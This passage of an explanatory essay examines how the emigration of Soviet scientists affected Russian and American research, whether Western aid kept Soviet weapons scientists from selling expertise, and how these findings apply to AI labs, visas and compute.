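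The scientists economists have studied most closely were not the worst affected at first. According to government estimates that Ganguli cites, the Academy of Sciences had lost 6.5% of its 1991 research staff by 1993, while industrial institutes had lost 31% and universities 35%. People in industry published less, so studies based on journal papers miss much of this decline.

Borjas and Doran's theoretical model helps to explain why stayers could benefit from departures and still be worse off than before. In its simplest form:

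change in a mathematician's productivity = φm + s(k − m)

Here m is the percentage change in the number of mathematicians, and k is the percentage change in resources such as posts and computers. φ measures how much mathematicians gain from one another's ideas, and s measures how much their output depends on resources. Suppose φ is 0.1 and s is 0.3, both invented values. If 10% of mathematicians leave and resources stay the same, those who remain lose 1% from losing their colleagues' ideas but gain 3% from having more resources each, so they become 2% more productive. If resources also fall by 30%, the same departures leave them 7% less productive.

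The second case is closer to what happened in Russia, where spending on civilian science from all sources fell to about a third of its 1990 level. Among scientists who stayed, those who lost many competitors did better than those who lost few, but both groups worked in a much poorer system.

For the same reason, these studies cannot measure what happened when a whole generation of teachers left. They compare scientists who lost more with scientists who lost less, so they would miss any harm that all Russian students shared from having fewer good teachers. Russian statistics do show that fewer people began and completed doctorates in the regions and fields that lost more scientists to emigration. Ganguli and Waldinger conclude that emigration harmed Russian doctoral students. Some of these regions may have been in deeper trouble, which would have driven away both professors and students, but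 given the German evidence, the loss of teachers probably did some of the damage.

### Departures from Russia since 2022

Russia has had another wave of departures since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Many scientists and technology workers left after Western countries imposed sanctions and Russia began to call up men for the army. Software developers are the easiest to track because many list their location on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The researcher Johannes Wachs found that by November 2022 about 11% of active Russian developers on the site listed a new country, compared with about 3% of developers from similar countries nearby. Much like the Soviet émigrés, those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed.

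The figures for scientists are rougher. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, used a public register of researchers to count at least 2,500 who had left by early 2024. The true number is probably higher, because registration is voluntary and researchers update their own entries, often late.

Unlike in the 1990s, Russia did not stop paying its scientists in 2022, and many people left to avoid the war or the government. The West was also harder to reach. The European Union made visas more expensive and more difficult for Russians to get, and many of those who left went to countries such as Armenia and Turkey. The Biden administration asked Congress to let Russians with advanced science degrees apply for American visas without an employer's sponsorship, much as the 1992 Act had done, but later dropped the idea.

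In principle, this wave could show what departures do to Russian science when its budget has not collapsed. Ganguli and Waldinger wrote in 2023 that the effects were still unclear and that researchers needed better data. Any fall in Russian output will also be hard to attribute to departures, because the scientists who stayed have lost many of their foreign partners. Among papers that Ukrainian scientists wrote with foreign coauthors, the share with a Russian coauthor fell by more than 40% between 2021 and 2022. In the 1990s, by contrast, Russian scientists were losing colleagues and pay just as working with the rest of the world became much easier.

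## Did Soviet weapons scientists sell their knowledge, and did Western aid prevent it?

A few Soviet weapons scientists probably sold their knowledge, but no evidence has emerged of the mass sale that Western governments feared. Western aid may have helped to prevent it, though nobody has shown by how much. Many recipients had never worked on weapons, and Russian policing, loyalty and family ties also kept scientists at home.

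### The fear of 1992

George Soros paid Soviet scientists to keep good science alive, but Western governments were worried specifically about weapons scientists. By early 1992, they feared that those who could no longer support their families would sell their expertise to Iraq, Iran, North Korea or terrorists, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Robert Gates, then CIA director, told Congress in 1992 that he was particularly concerned about biological weapons experts, whose skills had no civilian use.

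The hardship behind these fears lasted for years. PONARS Eurasia mentions reports of nuclear physicists going on hunger strike and looking for work as tram drivers. Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself in 1996 after his staff had gone unpaid for more than five months.

### What the programmes paid for

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, and a sister centre in Kiev followed. The US Energy Department added two programmes of its own, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) and the Nuclear Cities Initiative. The figures below come from the 2001 audit, except the number of people in IPP, which comes from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007).

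| Programme | Began | What it offered | Money | People paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow and Kiev science centres | First projects in 1994 and 1995 | Grants for civilian research | $328.5 million from all donors by March 2001 | About 21,000 senior weapons scientists by 2001 |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | 1994 | Research with American laboratories and companies, meant to lead to private jobs | About $110 million by December 2000 | 16,770 by April 2007, including people with no weapons experience |
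| Nuclear Cities Initiative | 1998 | New civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities | About $16 million by December 2000 | Did not pay scientists directly |

To get a grant from one of the science centres, a team wrote a proposal for civilian research, for example on cancer drugs or reactor safety. The team's government had to approve the proposal and certify which members were senior weapons scientists. The centre then sent the proposal to the donors. In Washington, officials from several departments checked whether the project conflicted with American policy, whether the science was sound and whether the work could help a weapons programme. They generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of the team. Before one meeting in 2001, American officials found 92 of 148 proposals to the Moscow centre acceptable but had enough money to fund only 31.

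The centres paid scientists through their personal bank accounts, and their institutes received no more than 10% of a project's cost for overheads. A senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Centre staff visited each project at least once and interviewed some of the scientists in private.

Most of this work was part-time. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters of them for 100 days or less. A hundred days' pay was still about as much as an average Russian earned in two years. But the centres had no right to ask what scientists did with the rest of their time, and the agreements did not forbid scientists to keep working on Russian nuclear weapons. The State Department replied that keeping track of them would be impractical. The grants therefore made weapons scientists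 less poor but did not necessarily take them out of weapons work. An American scientist quoted in Physics Today's *US Research Grants Are Critical to Former Soviet Weapons Scientists* said the purpose was to make sure they did not "become desperate".

Moving the scientists to the United States would have taken them further from most buyers, but the 1992 immigration Act allowed in no more than 750. Paying them at home required tact. Anne Harrington, an American official who worked on the programmes, said in Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999) that the United States had to show professional respect for Russian science and not treat Russia as a Third World country.

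### What scientists said they would do

The main evidence that the aid worked is *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005), a survey of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. The sample covers scientists whose fields could be relevant to weapons, but it leaves out the nuclear weapons designers at the atomic ministry's institutes because the ministry would not allow the survey there. Half of those surveyed had received a Western grant, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied.

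The survey asked scientists whether they would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. About a fifth said they would. Older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were less willing, but past weapons work made no difference. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball, reports that 12% of those with Western grants were willing to go, compared with 25% of those without. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing than those with only Russian grants, which did not seem to reduce willingness. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

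Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 percentage points between two groups of about 300 people. In a simple random sample, the gap would be about four times its standard error. The true standard error is larger because the scientists came from only 20 institutes, and colleagues may think alike.

A more serious problem is that the two groups may have differed before anyone received a grant. A scientist who wins Western money probably speaks better English, knows more foreigners and has a better chance of a job in Germany or California, all of which make a job in Tehran less attractive. The comparison with scientists who won Russian grants addresses part of this problem, since they are presumably good scientists too, but it doesn't account for differences in foreign contacts or attitudes towards the West.

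The unsuccessful applicants would make a better comparison group, because they also wanted Western money. There were only about 70 of them, and the 25% figure combines them with people who never applied. Ganguli could use the cutoff in the Soros programme to compare nearly identical scientists, but Ball and Gerber had no similar cutoff.

Respondents may also have given the answer that suited them. The State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own work, and Ball's employer, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, took part in IPP. A scientist hoping for another Western grant had good reason not to tell the interviewer he would move to North Korea.

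Even honest answers are a poor guide to what people would do. Saying yes was easy, but going meant leaving home and perhaps breaking Russian law. The question was also about working in one's field, and many chemists who would consider a post at an Iranian university would refuse to make weapons. But someone willing to sell weapons knowledge would be unlikely to admit it. Most respondents supported controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad.

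The American government had little other evidence. A 2004 White House review, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, gave the State Department's programmes full marks for purpose and planning but only 60% for results. One improvement planned for the following year was to look at ways of monitoring scientists' attitudes.

### Danilenko and Iran

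The best-known case is Vyacheslav Danilenko, an explosives expert who worked for about thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70. In 1995 he contacted the Iranian embassy, and then spent about six years lecturing for Iran. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that a foreign expert had helped Iran with research relevant to a nuclear weapon. Other sources identified the expert as Danilenko.

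Danilenko denied it. He told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that he had only taught Iranians how to use explosives to make tiny diamonds for industry, and that he knew nothing about nuclear physics. A former colleague quoted by Worldcrunch said Danilenko had begun making the diamonds in 1962, and London Review of Books' *Old News* describes them as his main interest for almost forty years, so they were not a cover story invented in 2011.

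The IAEA said it had confirmed Danilenko's contribution in several ways, including by interviewing him. David Albright, a former UN inspector, said the Iranian who hired Danilenko ran a centre in charge of secret nuclear work and was very unlikely to have hired him for help with industrial diamonds. Arab News cites a report that Danilenko told investigators he had thought he was helping with civilian engineering. Both accounts could be partly true, since Iran could have used what he taught without telling him its purpose.

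Western aid was badly designed for stopping someone like Danilenko. In The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, notes that the programmes covered only people still employed at their institutes, and Danilenko had left his in 1989. According to his former colleague, he also had civilian work when he approached the embassy, at a Ukrainian diamond company that employed him from 1992 to 1996.

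### Missile engineers and biologists

In late 1992 Russian security officers at a Moscow airport stopped several dozen people from flying to North Korea. The group was made up of missile specialists, mostly from a design bureau in the Urals city of Miass, and their families. Accounts differ about how many engineers were in the group and whether others had already got through. The Moscow science centre did not fund its first projects until 1994, so the security officers, rather than the centre's funding, kept this group in Russia.

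*Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (Parrish and Robinson, 2000) describes several later cases. In July 1998 Russia's security service admitted that two defence companies had used false documents to send employees to work in Iran despite travel restrictions. Because these trips were arranged by employers rather than by unemployed scientists acting alone, a research grant would not have removed the reason for them. Unnamed Chinese sources also said that Ukrainian missile experts were in North Korea to help with a launch that August, but this evidence is weaker because Parrish and Robinson received it second-hand.

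Iran tried hard to recruit people from the former Soviet biological weapons programme. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on these weapons, collected the evidence in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). According to a New York Times investigation he cites, Iranian officials offered scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova as much as $5,000 a month. Most refused. Russian scientists said that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran, but the newspaper's account does not establish what they did there. An Iranian opposition group also claimed that several Russians had signed contracts, some for only a year, but this deserves caution because the group wanted to discredit the Iranian government.

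The science centres paid scientists about $400 to $700 a month, far less than Iran offered. American officials thought the grants could still compete because they let people stay at home. Tucker likewise says few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an unfamiliar country, even for more money.

Some scientists could not find a buyer. Igor Domaradskij, a former head of the Obolensk bioweapons institute, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and to the president of Kalmykia, a region of southern Russia, the following year. Neither replied. If his account is accurate, he was desperate and willing to sell his knowledge but failed for lack of demand.

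About 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, emigrated in the 1990s to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want biological weapons. All these cases became known because someone confessed, informed, got caught or talked to a reporter. A scientist who helped a foreign programme by email from home could easily have gone unnoticed.

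### Foreign students in Russia

By the late 1990s American officials had begun to worry less about Russians moving abroad and more about foreigners coming to Russia to learn. The United States repeatedly protested that Iranian students were studying missile technology at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg. In July 1998 the Russian security service closed the course on national security grounds.

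Parrish and Robinson thought similar courses could easily continue elsewhere. Western sources had also accused the Bauman university in Moscow of training Iranian missile specialists. Parrish and Robinson's research centre spoke to staff there and found that they knew little about the rules against spreading weapons technology. Teaching is a good way to pass on tacit knowledge, and a professor can do it without emigrating or even doing anything secret.

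The aid programmes were poorly suited to this problem. They paid research institutes and seem to have largely ignored technical universities. A scientist with a part-time grant could still teach foreign students for the rest of the week.

### The auditors' findings

In 1999 American auditors found that 63% of IPP's money had been spent in the United States, mostly at the Energy Department's own laboratories, and that some of the scientists the programme paid were still helping weapons programmes, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Congress then barred the department from paying people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or their missiles.

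Eight years later GAO found that the department was still paying many such people. It examined payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of the participants, 3,472 (54%) claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. In 58 of the 97 projects, fewer than 60% of the participants had the Soviet-era experience that the department's rules required.

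The auditors also found in 2007 that 972 participants had been born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors visited said the money helped them hire and keep young scientists, some of whom might otherwise have moved to the West. The programme was meant to move Soviet weapons experts into other work, but it had partly become a way for Russian and Ukrainian institutes to keep staff. At institutes that still did weapons work, American money might even have been helping to train new weapons experts.

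The number of new jobs was also doubtful. The Energy Department claimed 2,790 private jobs, nearly a third of them part-time, but relied on companies and institutes for the count. One institute credited with 350 jobs could account for no more than 160. A nuclear fuel project had supposedly created 510, but most of those depended on another Energy Department contract, and only about a dozen people were still working on the project at the time of the audit. Scientists also waited between three months and a year to be paid, which must have made the grants much less useful to anyone who needed money urgently.

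In a letter printed with the audit, the department said that records for all its projects, unlike the auditors' sample, showed that most participants had weapons experience. The auditors doubted that it had been able to check all those records before replying, but they had admitted that their sample did not represent the whole programme. The department also argued that Russian and Ukrainian scientists' answers about weapons work were unreliable, and three laboratory officials told the auditors that Russian law forbade such questions. Secrecy could have led some people to hide their weapons work, but institutes also had a reason to exaggerate it, because projects with more weapons experts were more likely to win approval.

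The evidence about age does not depend on what scientists said about weapons. The department replied that no rule excluded young people, and that projects sometimes needed them to succeed commercially and so attract the older experts. This is a reasonable defence of including a few young people on a team, but a weaker one of recruiting those who had no weapons knowledge to sell. Some laboratory officials went further and told the auditors that the programme should include younger scientists because older colleagues could pass expertise on to them. That reasoning would justify paying new scientists indefinitely.

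Members of Congress raised another objection after the 2007 audit. According to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, some institutes that received American money also supplied Russia's project to build a nuclear power station at Bushehr in Iran. Critics said the United States was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme. Weiner considers it inaccurate to say the aid was funding Iranian weapons, but the overlap shows how little control donors had over an institute's other work.

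Supporters and critics also disagreed about whether keeping the institutes running was good for American security. In a 2011 Lincoln Daily News article, one critic said that supporting weapons institutes had probably undone any good the aid did. A supporter answered that the Russian military was much less of a threat than weapons programmes in Iran and North Korea. If he was right, keeping Russian laboratory staff away from those countries justified giving the laboratories some help.

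### Weiner's criticism and Schweitzer's defence

Weiner gives a bureaucratic explanation for these failures in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, which draws on her 2011 book. She argues that the programmes were supposed to create permanent civilian jobs but drifted towards "engagement", meaning short research projects. Paying a scientist for a few months was much easier than converting a weapons laboratory, especially in a country with little experience of markets. Officials could also tell Congress that they had engaged tens of thousands of experts, although the number of new jobs never exceeded a few thousand.

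The shift also changed whom the programmes helped. The older experts who had lost most of their income needed new careers. Younger scientists had more marketable skills and were happy to join a temporary project, but they often expected to stay in the weapons complex, where they had secure jobs. Weiner thought these younger scientists posed little risk.

Each department worked in its usual way, whether or not that suited the task. The Defense Department chose American companies to convert Russian factories partly by lowest bid, so it sometimes hired companies with no experience of Russia. Russians who had expected high-technology projects ended up making cheap consumer goods. The State Department wanted the donors to agree, so it chose projects that all of them could accept, even if few led to jobs. At the Energy Department, large and small laboratories fought over money.

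The programmes also failed to coordinate their visits. When officials from several of them asked to see the same secret sites and then created few jobs, some Russians concluded that the Americans had come to spy. Russia became less cooperative, which made it even harder to create jobs.

This account explains well why the programmes fell short of their official aims. It is less useful for judging whether they kept scientists from selling secrets, since a few months' pay at the right time could do that without creating a permanent job. Defenders of the science centres rely on this distinction. Glenn Schweitzer, the Moscow centre's first director, argued in *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* (2013) that it had done valuable work by bringing weapons scientists into international civilian research. He regretted that the governments involved had not turned the centre into a partnership of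 equals.

Schweitzer was hardly neutral, as he was a founder of the centre, but some evidence supports him. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61% of scientists said Western grants had encouraged their colleagues to do more work with non-military uses. Parrish and Robinson also thought the centre had changed the mood among weapons scientists by giving them a realistic way to use their skills in civilian research. Neither finding shows that anyone would have sold secrets without this support.

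### How Russia left

As Russia's economy recovered, its government came to see the aid as unnecessary and somewhat humiliating. The two governments did not renew the agreement behind the Nuclear Cities Initiative when it expired, and the programme ended in September 2006. That month the deputy head of Russia's atomic energy agency said the country no longer needed American help. In 2007 another senior official told the GAO auditors that IPP had lost its purpose because Russian scientists no longer posed a risk.

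Many aid recipients agreed that the risk had fallen. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said they were paying salaries regularly and saw little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern. They worried more about losing staff to the United States and Western Europe. The State Department had already begun to "graduate" institutes that could support themselves, but the Energy Department was running 35 projects at 17 institutes on the State Department's list. It also still based its targets on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 weapons experts at risk, though by 2006 it accepted that the number had fallen to about 35,000.

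In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the Moscow centre. Existing projects continued for a few years, Russia left in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. By then Russia was paying its weapons scientists again, so the withdrawal is not a good test of what would have happened without aid in 1994.

### Why there are so few known cases

If a fifth of the 30,000 to 75,000 senior Soviet weapons scientists had gone to work for hostile states, 6,000 to 15,000 people would have left, and foreign governments and journalists would surely have noticed. The known and alleged cases involve at most dozens of people, including those the police stopped. Even if many others escaped notice, far fewer people sold their knowledge than said they might.

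Western aid may be one reason there was no mass sale of knowledge. Parrish and Robinson thought it deserved at least part of the credit, but officials at the Moscow centre admitted that this was hard to prove. The timing suggests other things mattered too. The centres funded nothing before 1994, when Russian science had already been through two or three terrible years. If aid had been the only thing preventing a mass sale, the selling should have begun before then.

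Loyalty, family and policing all helped deter scientists from selling their knowledge in those years. Scientists in the survey expressed a strong sense of duty to Russia, and most people offered jobs in Iran turned them down. The security services stopped the group bound for North Korea and could watch the closed cities more easily than ordinary laboratories. Buyers also needed nuclear material, without which a warhead designer is of little use.

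Most of the known cases involve missiles or biological weapons, and Parrish and Robinson thought the aid programmes had paid too little attention to both. Only 4% of the Moscow centre's projects involved bioweapons specialists by 1996, and by 2001 four military biological institutes had still not submitted a proposal. If aid worked, we would expect more leaks where there was less of it. But nuclear scientists also lived under tighter security, and fewer buyers could use what they knew, so comparing types of weapon doesn't settle whether aid prevented leaks.

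Aid could still have been worthwhile even if it changed few people's behaviour. The known cases are too few and too poorly documented to show what share of willing scientists would actually have gone. If, purely for illustration, the share was one in a hundred, and a grant lowered willingness by 13 percentage points, as the survey suggests, then paying 21,000 scientists would have prevented about 27 sales, at roughly $12 million each. A government might think that cheap for a bomb designer but expensive for a chemist with no useful secrets.

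## Do findings from 1990s science apply to AI laboratories?

The findings from the 1990s apply only partly to AI laboratories. Soviet newcomers crowded out American mathematicians largely because universities kept the number of posts almost fixed. AI companies can create posts whenever they have the money, but their researchers also compete for compute, which takes longer to expand. Unlike Soviet scientists in 1992, AI researchers are highly paid and can usually find another well-funded employer if the United States refuses them a visa. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research.

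### When newcomers make researchers more productive

Borjas and Doran's model of the Soviet mathematicians who stayed works just as well for a country that researchers move to:

change in a researcher's productivity = φm + s(k − m)

As before, m is the percentage growth in researchers, and k is the percentage growth in the resources they share, including compute. φ is the strength of spillovers, and s is the share of output that depends on resources.

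Suppose that φ is 0.2, s is 0.4, and arrivals increase the number of researchers by 10%. All three numbers are invented.

| Growth in resources | Gain from new ideas | Effect of sharing resources | Change for each existing researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2% | −4% | −2% |
| 5% | +2% | −2% | 0% |
| 10% | +2% | 0% | +2% |

If resources stay fixed, existing researchers lose twice as much from sharing them as they gain from the newcomers' ideas. If resources grow as fast as the number of researchers, they keep the gain and lose nothing from sharing. They break even when resources grow by k = m(1 − φ/s), where m is the growth in the number of researchers, φ measures the gain from ideas and s measures the loss from sharing. Here k is 5%. If φ were larger than s, newcomers would help existing researchers even without new resources.

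A country can produce more research even if each existing researcher produces less. With fixed resources, 10% more people who are each 2% less productive still produce about 8% more in total, assuming everybody keeps working. American mathematics doesn't seem to have gained even that much in the 1990s, probably because some newcomers took posts from people who then left research.

It also assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing resources by working differently. That is often untrue in AI, where some questions can only be answered with a large training run. Borjas and Doran's fuller equation allows for this. If effort is half as good a substitute for resources (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1), the same arrivals reduce what an additional researcher contributes by 5% instead of 2%. Resources would then have to grow by about 7% to prevent a loss.

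The Soviet evidence cannot be used to find the true value of φ because, as Borjas and Doran point out, studies like theirs miss any gain that everyone shares. The model is therefore useful for working out what newcomers' effects depend on, but not for predicting how large those effects will be in AI.

### Compute that would have grown anyway

Only resources that grow because of the newcomers belong in k. Much of the growth in AI compute has other causes, such as demand from customers. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even with this growth, AI may not have enough resources for everyone, and newcomers could still do the harm they did in mathematics.

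But suppose a country's compute triples next year whether or not it admits foreign researchers. If 10% more people share it, each researcher will have far more compute than this year, but about 9% less than they would have had without the newcomers. With the invented values above, each will be about 2% less productive than they would have been. Nobody is likely to notice the loss, because everyone's output is rising, but the competition for compute is the same as it would be if compute weren't growing.

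Newcomers can cause some of the growth themselves. Investors may put more money into a company that has hired a well-known researcher, and a foreign founder may raise money that would not otherwise have gone into AI. A successful model also brings in revenue, which the company can spend on chips. But chip factories cannot raise production quickly, so some of the chips one company buys would otherwise have gone to another. A star researcher could therefore greatly increase the compute at one company while adding much less to the country's total. The country gains most if the chips would otherwise have gone abroad.

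No study seems to have measured how much compute follows a researcher to a new employer. The closest evidence is on whether companies expand at all when the government lets them hire a foreign worker.

### Companies that won and lost visa lotteries

The US government has often chosen among H-1B visa applications by lottery, which creates a good natural experiment. Winning and losing companies should be alike on average, so later differences between them are probably due to the visas.

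*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2021) studies the first such lotteries, for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. The immigration service accepted applications in order of arrival and drew lots only among those that arrived on the day the visas ran out. The study covers 7,243 applications from 2,750 companies.

Some companies had applied for several visas, so Doran and colleagues compared the number each company won with the number it could expect to win. A company with four applications and a 50% chance on each could expect two visas, so if it won three, they counted the third as luck.

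Doran and colleagues found that one extra visa led a company to employ about 1.5 fewer other workers, so its total staff shrank slightly. Other methods gave losses of 0.7 to 1.5 workers. They suggest that the newcomers may have worked longer or harder than the people they replaced, perhaps in the hope of getting another visa. They found no significant increase in patents over eight years, but some evidence of higher profits and lower pay per employee.

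Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*. They used data on about 20,000 companies to study the H-1B visa lottery of April 2007, when the US immigration service received 123,480 applications in two days for 65,000 visas and entered them all in the draw.

| | Doran and colleagues | Mahajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
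| Change in total staff per extra visa | −0.5 | +0.83 |
| Implied change in other workers | −1.5 | −0.17 |
| Other results | No clear effect on patents | Higher revenue and better odds of survival |

The −0.17 figure is based on the assumption that each visa brought in exactly one worker. Mahajan and colleagues found no net loss of jobs for American-born graduates. Their best estimate is a gain of 0.1 jobs per visa, and a loss of more than about 0.1 is unlikely.

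Each study has a weakness. Doran and colleagues looked at companies that happened to apply on one day, and their results are clearest for those with 30 or fewer employees. Mahajan and colleagues had no record of the companies that lost in 2007, so they inferred who had applied from a form that employers file with the Labor Department beforehand. This could have biased their results, because Doran and colleagues found about 1.6 such forms for every actual application. But when Mahajan and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 2020 lotteries, for which they had records of both winners and losers, the results were similar. Their study is probably the better guide to typical H-1B employers.

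Research on start-ups also supports their conclusion. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* links lower success rates in the lottery to lower survival among young companies in technology-intensive industries. In the study by Mahajan and colleagues, companies whose applications all won were 2.5 percentage points more likely to stay in business than those whose applications all lost.

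Few of the workers in these studies resembled frontier AI researchers. Doran and colleagues report that most applications were for "systems analysis and programming", and that the salaries were closest to those of computer support staff. A company that cannot hire a foreign support technician can usually hire someone else, but it would have much more trouble replacing one of the few hundred people who have carried out a very large training run.

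Mahajan and colleagues found that highly productive companies that paid high wages and employed skilled staff expanded most after winning the H-1B visa lottery, and also hired more Americans. Frontier AI companies fit that description, so they are among the employers most likely to grow when they can recruit abroad.

Some employees were worse off even at companies that grew. Young American-born graduates who had been at a winning company for some time earned about 5% less than similar people at losing companies, and were 3.6% more likely to leave. Most other employees seem to have benefited. Those who lost were the people newcomers could most easily replace, as in mathematics, where Americans who worked on Soviet topics did worst. Borjas and Doran's theory also predicts that once resources have fully adjusted, researchers gain on average, but those in the fields that receive the most newcomers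 can still lose.

Lottery studies cannot show the overall effect on a country, because a company that wins may grow by taking customers or staff from one that loses. They also compare companies within the United States, and a large company that loses can hire the same person abroad.

### Jobs that move abroad

In 2004 the main annual limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) used visa records and data on American multinationals to study how companies responded when they could not get visas. They hired 0.4 people abroad for each visa refused, and the most international companies hired 0.9.

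*Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary of the study by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that companies that depended heavily on skilled foreigners increased employment at their foreign branches by 27% more than other companies did. American multinationals carry out about 80% of US research and development.

Large AI companies already have laboratories in cities such as London and Zurich, so if the United States refused a researcher a visa, they could probably hire that person abroad, as the most international companies in Glennon's study did. A researcher in London can use chips in Texas, so the refusal would not leave more compute for American colleagues. Those colleagues would lose the chance to work side by side with the researcher, and American universities and start-ups would lose someone they might later have hired. A small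 start-up with no foreign office would have fewer options and might do without the researcher.

### Chips as the limit on talent

Soviet mathematicians could work with a desk and a library. An AI researcher without chips can read, write code and run small experiments, but cannot train a frontier model. A country that lacks chips will therefore get less from each researcher it attracts or keeps.

China is the clearest example. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in the country. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and sales records to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range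 of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips are weak, which Cottier and Bye blame on American export controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

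Horinger alone does not show how much compute China has. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed it, and some Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips. But the gap is so large that compute is very likely scarcer per researcher in China than in the United States.

In the version of the model where effort is a poor substitute for resources, s is larger when resources are scarce, so gaining or losing a researcher changes output less. Suppose 10% of a country's researchers leave while its chips stay the same. With φ at 0.2 and s at 0.4, each remaining researcher becomes 2% more productive, and total output falls by about 8%. If s is 0.7, each becomes 5% more productive, and total output falls by between 5% and 6%. The Soviet mathematicians who published slightly more after their competitors left benefited in a similar way.

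This weakens the argument that the United States hurts China whenever it recruits a Chinese researcher. The exception is an engineer who can get more out of each chip. Halving the computing needed for a training run in effect doubles the number of chips available for it, so losing that engineer would badly hurt a country with few chips. The size of the data centre also matters much less for ideas that researchers can test on a handful of chips.

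### Shared ideas and secret ones

Soviet mathematicians brought decades of results that Americans had not read. AI researchers in Beijing and San Francisco have mostly read the same papers and used the same open models, so a newcomer to an American AI company is less likely to bring a body of unfamiliar ideas and more likely to have skills that overlap with those of existing staff. The gain from new ideas could therefore be smaller than it was in mathematics, and the competition between newcomers and existing staff could be greater.

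The inflow is also much steadier than the one after 1991. Many foreign researchers spend years in the country as students before they take a job, so employers have time to raise money and order chips, whereas American mathematics departments had no such warning. Because these researchers learned some of their skills in the United States, they are useful to American employers immediately but have less to teach them.

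A newcomer may have unpublished knowledge of how a previous employer trained its models. Companies protect this knowledge closely. METR, a group that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

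When a mathematician publishes a theorem, every rival can use it. An AI researcher's discovery may help several hundred colleagues immediately but reach the rest of the country only months later, through a paper, a leak or a change of job, so φ is probably high inside a company and lower for the country. People inside the company also work together directly, as did the Soviet mathematicians who suffered when they lost outstanding coauthors.

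Secrecy also makes the effects hard to measure. Borjas and Doran could count every mathematician's papers before and after 1992. A similar study of frontier AI would need company records of who worked on what and how much compute they used, which companies have good reason to keep private.

### High pay and a small number of experienced people

Small emergency grants like Soros's would do little to keep AI researchers, who are very well paid. A programme to retain the leading ones would have to offer something their salaries cannot easily buy, such as secure residence for their families or freedom to publish.

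High pay also changes the effects of displacement. A young mathematician who lost out to an émigré might not find any research post, whereas a young AI researcher who loses out to a foreign colleague will probably find work at another company, but may get less compute, a lower salary or a less interesting project. Unemployment figures would not show these losses. In Russia, the largest loss caused by poverty was that trained scientists gave up research to become traders and handymen, and this has no obvious counterpart in AI today.

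In AI, however, a few people can be a large share of those with the scarcest skills. The 336 Soviet mathematicians who went to the United States equalled little more than 1% of the American profession. If 200 people have the experience to lead a frontier training run, 20 arrivals increase that group by 10%. So the percentage in the model can be large even when very few visas are involved.

Averages from mathematics are a poor guide to such a small group, since one unusually good or bad hire could outweigh the rest. The most relevant Soviet results concern top mathematicians. The best Americans mostly kept their old topics, and losing an outstanding coauthor hurt the mathematicians left behind. Both results suggest that exceptional people gain more from one another than ordinary researchers do, but each is based on a small part of the data.

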